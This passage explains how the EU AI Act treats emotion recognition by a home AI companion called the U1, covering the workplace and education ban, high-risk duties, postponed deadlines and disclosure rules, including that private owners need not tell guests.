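The rules protect only users in China. The EU's AI Act permits a companion that reads its owner's emotions at home, but since February 2025 it has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A European car dealer, for example, could not use a U1 to monitor the moods of its sales staff. Under the Act, emotion recognition means inferring emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, and the preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue. The Act classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, so makers will have to manage the risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, and businesses that use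 emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. Private owners have no such duty, so their guests may not know that a U1 is reading their faces.
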